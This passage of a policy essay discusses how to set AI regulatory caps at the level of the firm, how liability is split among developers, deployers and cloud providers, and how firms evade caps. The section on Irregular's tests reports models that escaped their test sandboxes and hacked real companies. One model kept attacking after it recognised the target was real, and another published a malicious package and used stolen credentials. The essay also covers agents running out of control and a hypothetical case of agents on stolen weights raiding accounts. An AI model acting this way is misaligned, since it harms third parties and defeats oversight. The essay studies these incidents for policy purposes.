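DeepSeek's V3 is the obvious problem for a spending trigger. At $2 a chip-hour, the reported training run would have cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, rules on the largest firms may not be enough. They suggest separate rules for those developers while there are few of them, but doubt that this would last. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might then become necessary, which would threaten personal liberty. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using advanced AI.

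They argue that such a world would still need rules on large developers, since the newest risks would continue to appear first at the companies with the most advanced systems. That seems right, but it justifies the rules as an early warning, not a complete defence. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by letting a regulator apply the rules to a small developer by name, as the European Commission can for models below its compute threshold.

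A government has little leverage over a foreign developer that does no business in its country. Kwon flew to Sydney because OpenAI wants Australian customers and has a reputation to repair. The Australian government also had reasons to maintain the relationship, since it hopes American AI companies will invest in the country. A laboratory with no customers, staff or money in Australia could have ignored the inquiry. The EU's percentage fine has the same limit, because a company that doesn't sell in Europe has little reason to pay it. A government's remaining influence over such a developer comes mostly through the chips the developer needs.

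A rule on the firm doesn't bind outsiders who run published or stolen weights. It can only require the developer to guard the weights beforehand or assess the risks of publishing them. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone is hurt, which would give governments a warning that California's law doesn't provide.

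### Promises that firms can change

Developers can rewrite the safety frameworks that current laws hold them to. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. The piece doesn't list the commitments, so readers can't judge how serious each change was.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend. He called this a substantial increase. Nothing he described would stop OpenAI from cutting the share next year, and outsiders have no way to measure it.

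ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards that every framework must meet. Regulators would update the standards regularly and could relax a technical requirement as safety methods improved, but only if the public remained at least as well protected as before. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

This would stop a developer from lowering its own standard below the legal minimum, but not from dropping promises that went beyond it. The regulator would need staff who understand the technology as well as the companies do. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

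### Whether the rules protect the largest firms

A high spending threshold answers most of David Sacks's complaint that compliance costs favour big laboratories, since a start-up that spends $100 million has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the threshold keeps a regulator's few experts focused on the companies that matter most.

Compliance still takes a larger share of the budget of companies just above the threshold. If it costs $20 million a year, it takes 2% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion and 0.1% of the budget of one that spends $20 billion. A growing laboratory might sell itself to a larger rival that already pays for a compliance department. The FRONTIER Act reduces this pressure by adding duties in two steps as a developer's spending and revenue grow.

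Unlike a reporting duty, a cap would hold back the largest developer while smaller ones caught up. Leading developers that support reporting rules may therefore still oppose a cap. A cap wouldn't shrink a company that was already dominant; that would be a matter for competition law, and possibly for breaking up the company.

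## Dividing duties among developers, deployers, compute providers and users

A limit on the firm leaves open which firm it binds. When an agent empties a bank account, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third rented out the chips, while the account's owner supplied the password. Lawmakers can divide the work of preventing this by asking four questions about each duty:

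- Who can see the risk?
- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?
- Who can stop the harm once it starts?
- Who can pay for it?

The question about cheap prevention comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The other three questions cover what his test can miss, since people can't prevent a risk they can't see, prevention sometimes fails, and a company with no money has little to fear from a fine.

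| Duty | Who can see the risk | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who can stop it | Who can pay | Best place for the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Developer | Developer, because one set of tests serves every customer | Developer, by delaying release | Usually the developer | Developer; the deployer tests its own set-up |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Deployer; the user knows what the task needs | Deployer, when it issues the passwords | Deployer or user, by withdrawing them | Deployer, if it is large enough | Deployer, with narrow settings as the default |
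| Keeping logs | Each party sees only its own part | Whoever runs the agent's software | Whoever reads the logs in time | Anyone, since storage is cheap | Deployer; the developer keeps its own record of requests |
| Shutting down | Deployer for one agent; developer for a fault in every copy | Whoever built the stop control | Deployer, developer or compute provider, each for what it runs | Developer or compute provider | Each party for what it runs, with the compute provider as a backstop |

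The duty to test is easy to assign because the same company is best placed to prevent harm and to compensate victims. The duty to limit an agent's permissions is harder to assign. A two-person start-up that gives its agent access to customers' bank accounts can prevent a theft at the lowest cost but couldn't repay the victims. The start-up should still have the duty, because the developer doesn't know which accounts the agent needs. Another party may then have to guarantee compensation.

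### What EU law requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to whoever trained the model. Its separate rules on finished AI systems divide duties between the provider that puts a system on the market and the deployer that uses it at work. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, control critical infrastructure or serve as safety parts in medical devices. Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, and renting out chips doesn't make a company a provider or a deployer.

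For a high-risk system, the Act divides the four duties in the table as follows:

- The provider must assess the risks and test the system before selling it.
- The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained staff to the job. The Act says nothing specific about an agent's passwords or spending.
- The provider must build in automatic logging. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
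- The provider must include a way to interrupt the system. A deployer that suspects a serious risk must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules.

This is close to the division in the table, except that permissions fall between the two parties.

A deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a shop that licenses a general chatbot to answer customers and then uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The chatbot's original provider must give the shop the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the original provider clearly prohibited customers from turning the chatbot into a high-risk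 system.

Information should therefore pass down the chain in stages. Since August 2025, the company that trained the model has had to tell the company building on it what the model can and can't do. The system's provider then gives the deployer instructions covering accuracy, known risks and oversight. Suppliers of other tools and components must agree in writing what they will share, though makers of most free and open-source tools are exempt. Reports of serious incidents go back up the chain.

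The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the AI Act's duties on systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amended *Article 113* delays both the duties of providers and deployers and the rule on when a deployer becomes a provider. Most of the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026.

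Even after 2027, these rules will miss many agents. The Act doesn't classify a coding agent as high-risk just because it can break into another company's systems. It also excludes most testing done before a system goes on sale, when several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. To get compensation, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If two companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

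Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use purely for work. A company hacked by somebody's agent would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI but abandoned it in 2025.

### How US law treats an agent's actions

American agency law makes employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It doesn't fit AI neatly, because under a leading restatement of that law a computer program can't legally be an agent. Courts are more likely to treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. This is mostly settled for contracts, since nearly every state has adopted a statute under which automated programs can form a binding contract that no person reviewed.

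For other harms, the usual claim is *negligence*. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused the loss. One classic test compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat a claim by a business whose only loss is a wasted order.

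California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*). Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, when it rejected the airline's claim that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

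Some claims depend on intent, which is harder to establish for software. Lee and colleagues summarise a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who would let courts attribute an AI's conduct to people or companies without treating the AI as a legal person. Courts would consider five factors in deciding whether to treat the conduct as intentional: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was used. No court has adopted this test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a 14-year-old's death after he used a chatbot, a Florida federal court let several claims proceed on ordinary arguments about product design and foreseeable harm.

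State laws aimed at deployers are narrower. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A Texas law that took effect the same month bars, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. In Utah, a business accused of breaking consumer law can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. These laws barely address agents that act outside their permissions.

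The first lawsuits over runaway agents rely on older law. In September 2026, a public interest nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

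California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

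That reply would be a weak defence in a negligence case. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few other tugs had them. But the reply may still affect how a judge sees the case, since other companies' tests went wrong too.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and orders requiring monitoring and secure testing. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000, so the orders would matter far more. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and includes a strict liability claim.

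### The tests run by Irregular

The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing environment. Another group of incidents began in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli start-up the laboratories had hired. Irregular builds simulated company networks and asks AI models to break into them, so that developers can learn how dangerous a model is before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached the real internet from Irregular's tests and got into other organisations' systems.

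Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Its instructions had told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access. Each of the three cases involved a different model:

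- The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real website. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It realised in every run that the company was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials stolen from that company to go further into its systems.
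- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It said both sides could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the tests live and read the records more thoroughly. It added that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

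Meta blamed the contractor, Irregular, saying that its misconfiguration had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Irregular told reporters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. OpenAI also described a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment.

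Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) says Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with publicly available login details. Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped when it realised the companies were real, and that the tester had since changed its procedures. It didn't consider this misalignment. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google also said the incidents didn't require public disclosure because its safety mechanisms had worked.

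In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts part of the blame. Its engineers had missed the real website when they chose the fictional company's name, and internet access was on when it shouldn't have been. Irregular says the models' instructions included the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and that nobody told the models to go outside that network. Anthropic says its prompt put no limits on where Claude could look. Irregular also promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers.

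The choice between "misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" matters because a misconfiguration by Irregular is one company's mistake, while a misunderstanding involves both companies. Outsiders can't settle which happened without the contracts and messages, and Irregular hasn't helped. Martin (2026) reported in August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company wouldn't say whether the flaw had affected other customers. Google's case became public six weeks later.

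Irregular was in the best position to prevent the harm with little effort, because it ran the network and could have blocked outgoing traffic. It could also have used a web address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real company can own it. That would have avoided sharing a name with a real company, but it would not have stopped a model that scanned 9,000 other targets.

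The laboratories had duties of their own, because they supplied models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, and it says those would have blocked what Claude did. A test of a model's full hacking ability has to run without them, so whoever turns them off should confirm that the test environment is isolated. Trying once to load an outside web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the problem.

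The classic negligence test leads to the same answer. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. If each had caused $1 million of harm, the expected harm per run would have been about $43, and a precaution that prevented all six would have been worth up to $6 million. Checking a network for internet access costs a tiny fraction of that.

Detecting the incidents was harder but possible. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything because the models are supposed to be attacking. But Anthropic identified all three of its incidents, the earliest from April, within a day of starting its review, so either company could have looked sooner.

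The attacked organisations also had weak security, including weak passwords. In many US states a court would reduce a careless victim's compensation. A reduction seems fair when the password was easy to guess, although the victims had not agreed to take part in a test.

The simplest question is who could pay victims, and Anthropic has far more money than Irregular. Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June were more than 1,600 times the amount Irregular has raised. American law usually doesn't make a customer liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but there are exceptions for inherently dangerous work. Victims could argue that running an unguarded hacking model is inherently dangerous, and that the laboratory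 was careless itself. The laboratory and Irregular could agree by contract how to divide any damages, but that contract wouldn't bind the victims.

### When agents from several companies act together

At least the laboratories and Irregular knew they were working together. When one company's agent hires another's, there may be no such agreement.

Suppose a business asks its purchasing agent, built by company X, to order 200 boxes of paper worth about $8,000. The agent asks a pricing agent built by company Y for a quote on "200 units". Y's agent sells by the pallet, so it quotes $200,000. X's agent passes the order to a payment agent built by company Z, which pays because the total is below its $250,000 limit. The business ends up with 200 pallets of paper, even though Y's agent answered the request it received and Z's agent enforced its limit. No one at the three companies saw the whole exchange.

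Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why existing doctrines would be hard to apply to a case like this. Product liability has rules for makers of component parts, but they assume a manufacturer chose the parts. Here X's agent chose them while running, so a court would have to decide whether X had assembled a product without knowing what went into it. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the act, and no person authorised this combination of agents. The three companies could be joint wrongdoers, but the business would have to show what each contributed. AB 316 stops all three from blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle which of them is at fault.

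The EU's written agreements between suppliers and providers have a similar weakness, because an agent can pick a tool from a company that has no agreement with the agent's provider. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf.

Records would help most in assigning responsibility. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. A verifiable identity for each agent would connect the log to a company. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for tracing agents' actions, but companies don't have to use it.

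Voluntary logging works badly across a chain of companies. If 80% of companies keep usable logs and each decides independently, a chain of three has a complete record about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a chain of five about a third of the time. Logs are also most likely to be missing where a company has something to hide.

Companies will object that instructions contain customers' data and trade secrets. Each could keep its own full log and pass on only a shared job number and a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. After an accident, a court could order the companies to produce their logs and check them against the hashes. This would protect privacy in ordinary cases, though an honest company would still have to store much sensitive material.

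Srinivasan suggests three possible rules for who pays when the logs don't settle the matter: each company could be liable for the whole loss, each could pay its share of the fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the lead agent is responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption gives the victim one defendant to look for. If a different company deploys the lead agent, the presumption would work better against that company, since it decides which outside agents the lead agent may use and can require them to keep logs. In the paper order, though, the deployer is the victim, so the presumption should fall on X.

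### Strict liability, joint liability and insurance

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm their models cause, even if they were careful. Victims wouldn't need to find a careless decision in a company's private records. Developers would have a reason to consider how many agents they run, as well as how carefully they run each one. But a developer can't see every password its customers hand over, and would have to pay for their carelessness. Someone who publishes open weights couldn't monitor the users or charge them for the risk, so the rule might stop anyone with assets to lose from publishing weights. The case for the rule is strongest when a developer runs its own model with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July, because the developer then controls the model, the permissions and the off-switch.

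*Liability on deployers* is based on the control that a business has over its agent's tasks and access. Victims can usually find the deployer, as Air Canada's passenger could. But a deployer can't inspect the model, and a small one has little power to negotiate with the developer over who bears the loss. Anthropic warned investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Developers that expect such claims will try to pass them to customers by contract. A fault in the model could then bankrupt deployers, who have little power to prevent it.

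Under *joint liability*, a victim can collect the full loss from any responsible company, which then recovers what it can from the others. Suppose three companies cause a $1 million loss, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault, and the second is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $700,000. Under joint liability, the victim gets the full $1 million, and the other two companies pay about $714,000 and $286,000. This gives companies a strong reason to check which companies' agents their own agents deal with. It could also shut out new companies, because companies don't want partners whose share of a loss they might have to pay. A company with 1% of the fault could owe the whole sum, which is why many US states have limited the rule.

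*Compulsory insurance* would guarantee compensation even when a start-up fails. Insurers could also insist on precautions, such as a tested firewall for a company in Irregular's position. But agents running on the same model can fail together. Suppose 10,000 deployers each buy $100,000 of cover, and 1% of them claim the full amount in a normal year. Claims come to $10 million, so a premium of $1,000 covers them. If one fault in the shared model affects every deployer in the same week, claims reach $1 billion, or a century of premiums. Insurers also have almost no history of losses from agents to help them set prices. It would be more manageable to start by requiring cover only for hacking tests and agents that move large sums.

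*Duties on compute providers* are attractive because there are few large providers, they have money, and they can switch off a machine when the developer and the deployer can't or won't. But a provider usually can't tell a hacking test from a real attack without reading its customers' work. If providers were liable for everything that happened on their chips, they would either read that work or refuse customers who looked risky, including legitimate security researchers. A narrower duty that suits what providers can do would require them to know who their customers are, as some proposals already do, keep a working contact for emergencies, and quickly cut off a named machine when a court or regulator orders it. If an agent moves to another provider, the order must apply there too.

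## One cap written four ways

Suppose a government fears that someone could use AI agents to buy up a market before anyone notices. It rules that no operation may control more than $10 million of spending through AI agents without a licence, counting the total its agents may spend at any one time. Larkfield, an invented dealer in spare parts, has no licence. It runs 100 purchasing agents, each allowed to spend $1 million. Half of them run on one open model and half on another, using chips that Larkfield rents from three cloud companies.

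The drafter still has to decide what counts as an operation:

| The cap applies to | What the regulator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | $1 million | Never reached |
| Each set of weights | $50 million from Larkfield, plus what strangers' agents may spend | Exceeded by everyone who uses the model |
| The operator's chips | About five chips across three clouds | No dollar figure to compare with the cap |
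| The firm | $100 million | Exceeded ten times over |

With the cap on each agent, Larkfield could raise every budget to $10 million, control $1 billion in all, and still comply.

The cap on weights catches Larkfield but also people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose 4,000 small shops use the first open model, each with one agent that may spend $5,000. They add $20 million, which brings the model's total to $70 million. If Larkfield withdrew its agents, the shops alone would still be at twice the cap, and each would need a licence to spend $5,000. Larkfield could spread its agents over ten little-used models, with $10 million on each. In practice, nobody could work out these totals, because nobody records who runs an open model.

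The rule limits money, and there is no sensible way to convert dollars into chips, because an agent uses roughly the same computing to place a $1 million order as a $10 order. At the earlier estimate of 20 agents per chip, Larkfield needs about five chips, which it could rent from several cloud companies without renting more than two from any of them. An insurer with 10,000 agents answering customers' questions would need 500 chips and might control no spending at all. A chip limit low enough to catch Larkfield would stop the insurer long before it caught anyone dangerous.

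The cap on the firm gives the right answer. The regulator can check the $100 million against Larkfield's bank and card records, and it can send an order to the directors.

### Splitting into twelve companies

Larkfield's owner now divides the business among 12 companies, none of which needs a licence. Eight of them run eight agents each and four run nine, and the average is about $8.3 million per company. At the $500 assumed earlier for each false controller, the split costs $6,000.

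Counting affiliates together brings the total back to $100 million. How well this works depends on the test for an affiliate, and American regulators use several tests.

The export agency BIS wrote its *Affiliates Rule* because some companies on its restricted lists traded through affiliates with different names, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule extends the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. It adds stakes together, so two listed parties with 30% and 20% reach the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). But the test depends only on ownership. If Larkfield's owner kept 49% of each company, sold the rest to passive investors and kept the right to run all 12, a test like this would treat them as separate.

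The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which limits how large a position one trader may hold in some markets, looks at control. *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* (Daly and Preiserowicz) explains that a stake of 10% or more can be evidence of control. Under that test, the 49% stakes would probably count.

When banks add up a customer's cash for the day to see whether it passes the $10,000 reporting line, they start from the opposite presumption, that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if one person owns them all. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes what can overturn the presumption, such as shared staff and premises or one company repeatedly paying another's bills. In its example, a bank knows that two companies share an owner and an address and constantly mix their money. When one deposits $6,000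 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank has to report $11,000.

That presumption makes sense when the only consequence is having to file a form. For a cap, it would let Larkfield's owner avoid the limit until some bank noticed the shared address. A drafter should count commonly owned companies together unless the owner proves that they run separately. This would burden investment funds, which may hold stakes in dozens of unconnected businesses. As a compromise on the CFTC's own rule, its staff lets traders who qualify for an exemption skip filing a notice unless the regulator or an exchange asks for one, and then gives them five business days, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025).

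The owner may also hide the connection so well that no bank or regulator can add the companies together. American cash rules deal with this by making the splitting itself an offence, called *structuring*. Under the definition in QuickCEN's *31 CFR § 1010.100(xx)*, someone can commit it without taking more than $10,000 to any single bank in a day. A similar clause would make it illegal to divide Larkfield to avoid the licence, though a prosecutor would have to prove that purpose.

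The definition of affiliate should cover companies abroad too. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but export law didn't restrict their subsidiaries' use of AI.

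### Twelve owners who act alike

Now suppose the 12 companies belong to 12 people who have never met. Each has bought the same purchasing agent, built on the same model, and gives it about $8.3 million to spend. When the price of a bearing falls, all the agents buy within the same minute. The effect on the market is the same as when Larkfield had $100 million. But nobody controls more than one company and nobody has split anything, so neither the affiliate test nor the structuring clause applies.

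A broader definition of the firm would help only a little. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats several legal entities as one AI developer if they are in a formal partnership. That would cover dealers who had signed an agreement, but these 12 haven't.

The CFTC has tried to go further with its current rule, which requires a trader to add up positions in accounts or funds that follow "substantially identical" strategies. But the rule applies only when one trader is connected to all the accounts, so it wouldn't cover unconnected traders who use the same strategy. The CFTC's staff also don't enforce it unless someone wilfully evades the position limits. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) notes that three financial industry groups asked for the latest extension of this relief. Their request is evidence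 that the rule is burdensome, though not that it is useless.

Counting the 12 dealers as one would leave each with about $830,000 of the $10 million allowance and repeat the mistake of the cap on weights. It would be fairer to find out who decides what the agents buy. If the product's seller writes the agents' instructions and can change them overnight, the seller directs $100 million of spending and should need the licence. When an account regularly follows someone else's trading suggestions, futures regulators have long treated that as evidence that the other person controls the account.

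If each dealer writes its own instructions and the model leads them all to the same choice, there's no one to license, so the cap doesn't apply to them. The marketplace could still pause orders when agents' purchases of one product pass a set amount in an hour. That would delay some honest buyers, but it would work no matter who owned the agents.

### Stolen weights with no operator

In the second invented case, a thief steals the weights of a closed model and disappears. Copies of the model run on 60 servers with eight chips each, rented under false names from twelve small cloud companies in several countries. At 20 agents per chip, the 480 chips can run 9,600 agents. The agents have broken into business payment accounts holding $30 million and use some of the money to pay the rent, which is about $23,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

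This is three times the $10 million cap, but the regulator has no firm to send an order to. An order to suspend the model would reach only the developer and its customers.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the cloud companies can still act because they can verify who their customers are. A provider that finds a false name can close the account without proving what the server is running. It can then preserve the disks and logs as evidence, look for accounts that used the same payment details, and warn the other 11 companies.

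If nine of the 12 providers cooperate, they can switch off 45 of the 60 servers. The agents might then rent replacements from the other three, so the warning has to come with an order to every provider the government can compel. Providers elsewhere may ignore it. If the thief owned the chips, no provider could switch them off.

Banks may be faster in this case, because once they freeze the stolen accounts, the agents can't rent computing for the next day. But this would do little against agents that had months of computing already paid for, or that ran on hacked machines.

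### A main limit and a backstop

Both cases call for a second limit that someone else enforces using different records. Suppose the main limit misses 20% of evaders and the second misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, 6% escape both. If both limits rely on the same register of company owners, one false entry can defeat both, and as many as 20% could escape.

| Harm | Main limit | Backstop |
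|---|---|---|
| One agent makes a bad purchase | Spending limit on the agent's card | Spending limit on the firm's whole account |
| One operator controls too much spending | Cap on the firm and its affiliates | Banks add up accounts that share owners, staff or premises |
| Several agents together leak private records | The firm limits their combined permissions | Whoever stores the records blocks bulk transfers |
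| One model has a dangerous ability | Limit on the weights before release | Developers report theft, and cloud companies close accounts running stolen copies |
| One operator gathers too much computing | Cap on the firm's total across all sites | Cloud companies pool customer records |
| Many owners' agents make the same move | Licence for whoever writes their shared instructions | The marketplace pauses orders |

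### A drafter's checklist

1. **Name the harm and the quantity.** Larkfield's rule concerned dollars, so chips could not be its point of attachment.
2. **Try the firm first.** Count every company that the same people own or control, at home or abroad, and let the owner prove that a company is independent. Add a clause against splitting.
3. **Limit the weights if the model itself is the danger.** Apply the limit before release.
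4. **Use chips for harms that grow with computing, and for cases where there may be no firm to find.** Each cloud company should count all its sites together, as eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires of a bank's domestic branches.
5. **Limit single agents to contain mistakes.** Don't rely on these limits to restrain an operator.
6. **Choose a backstop for each harm.** Name the party that will enforce it, and check that it doesn't depend on the same records as the main limit.
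7. **Collect figures before the rule takes effect.** A regulator needs to know what spending looked like beforehand to notice when firms start avoiding the line.

### Signs of evasion

*Accounts cluster just under the line.* The best evidence comes from mergers, because American companies must report deals above a certain size to the government. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the values that trigger review. In the invented market, a regulator could count firms by how much spending their agents control. If the counts in neighbouring spending ranges implied 50 firms between $9 million and $10 million, and there were 70, the excess would be the same 40%. Some of those firms may have stopped growing to avoid the licence, which is legal, so clustering is a reason to ask questions,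 not proof of an offence. Careful evaders will stay further from the line, as eight of Larkfield's companies did with $8 million each.

*Many small firms appear at once.* The regulator should compare their founding dates, addresses, staff and the accounts that pay their bills. It should also track the people behind them, because founders and staff of spyware companies often reappear at new firms after the old ones attract scrutiny. The Atlantic Council piece advises governments to watch for this in AI too. Online accounts need the same attention. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 1,200 per account, so a check on each account's volume would probably have found nothing unusual.

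*Reported totals fall while activity rises.* When Larkfield splits, its $100 million disappears from the total for firms above the line, though its agents buy as much as before. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found a similar effect in mergers after the United States abruptly raised the size above which companies had to notify the government of a deal. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. An official who watched only the notifications would have thought merger activity had fallen.

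A regulator therefore needs a second measure that the firms don't report themselves, such as card networks' records of how much agents spend. The regulator also has to compare periods with the same threshold, because raising the threshold reduces the reported total even if nobody is evading it.
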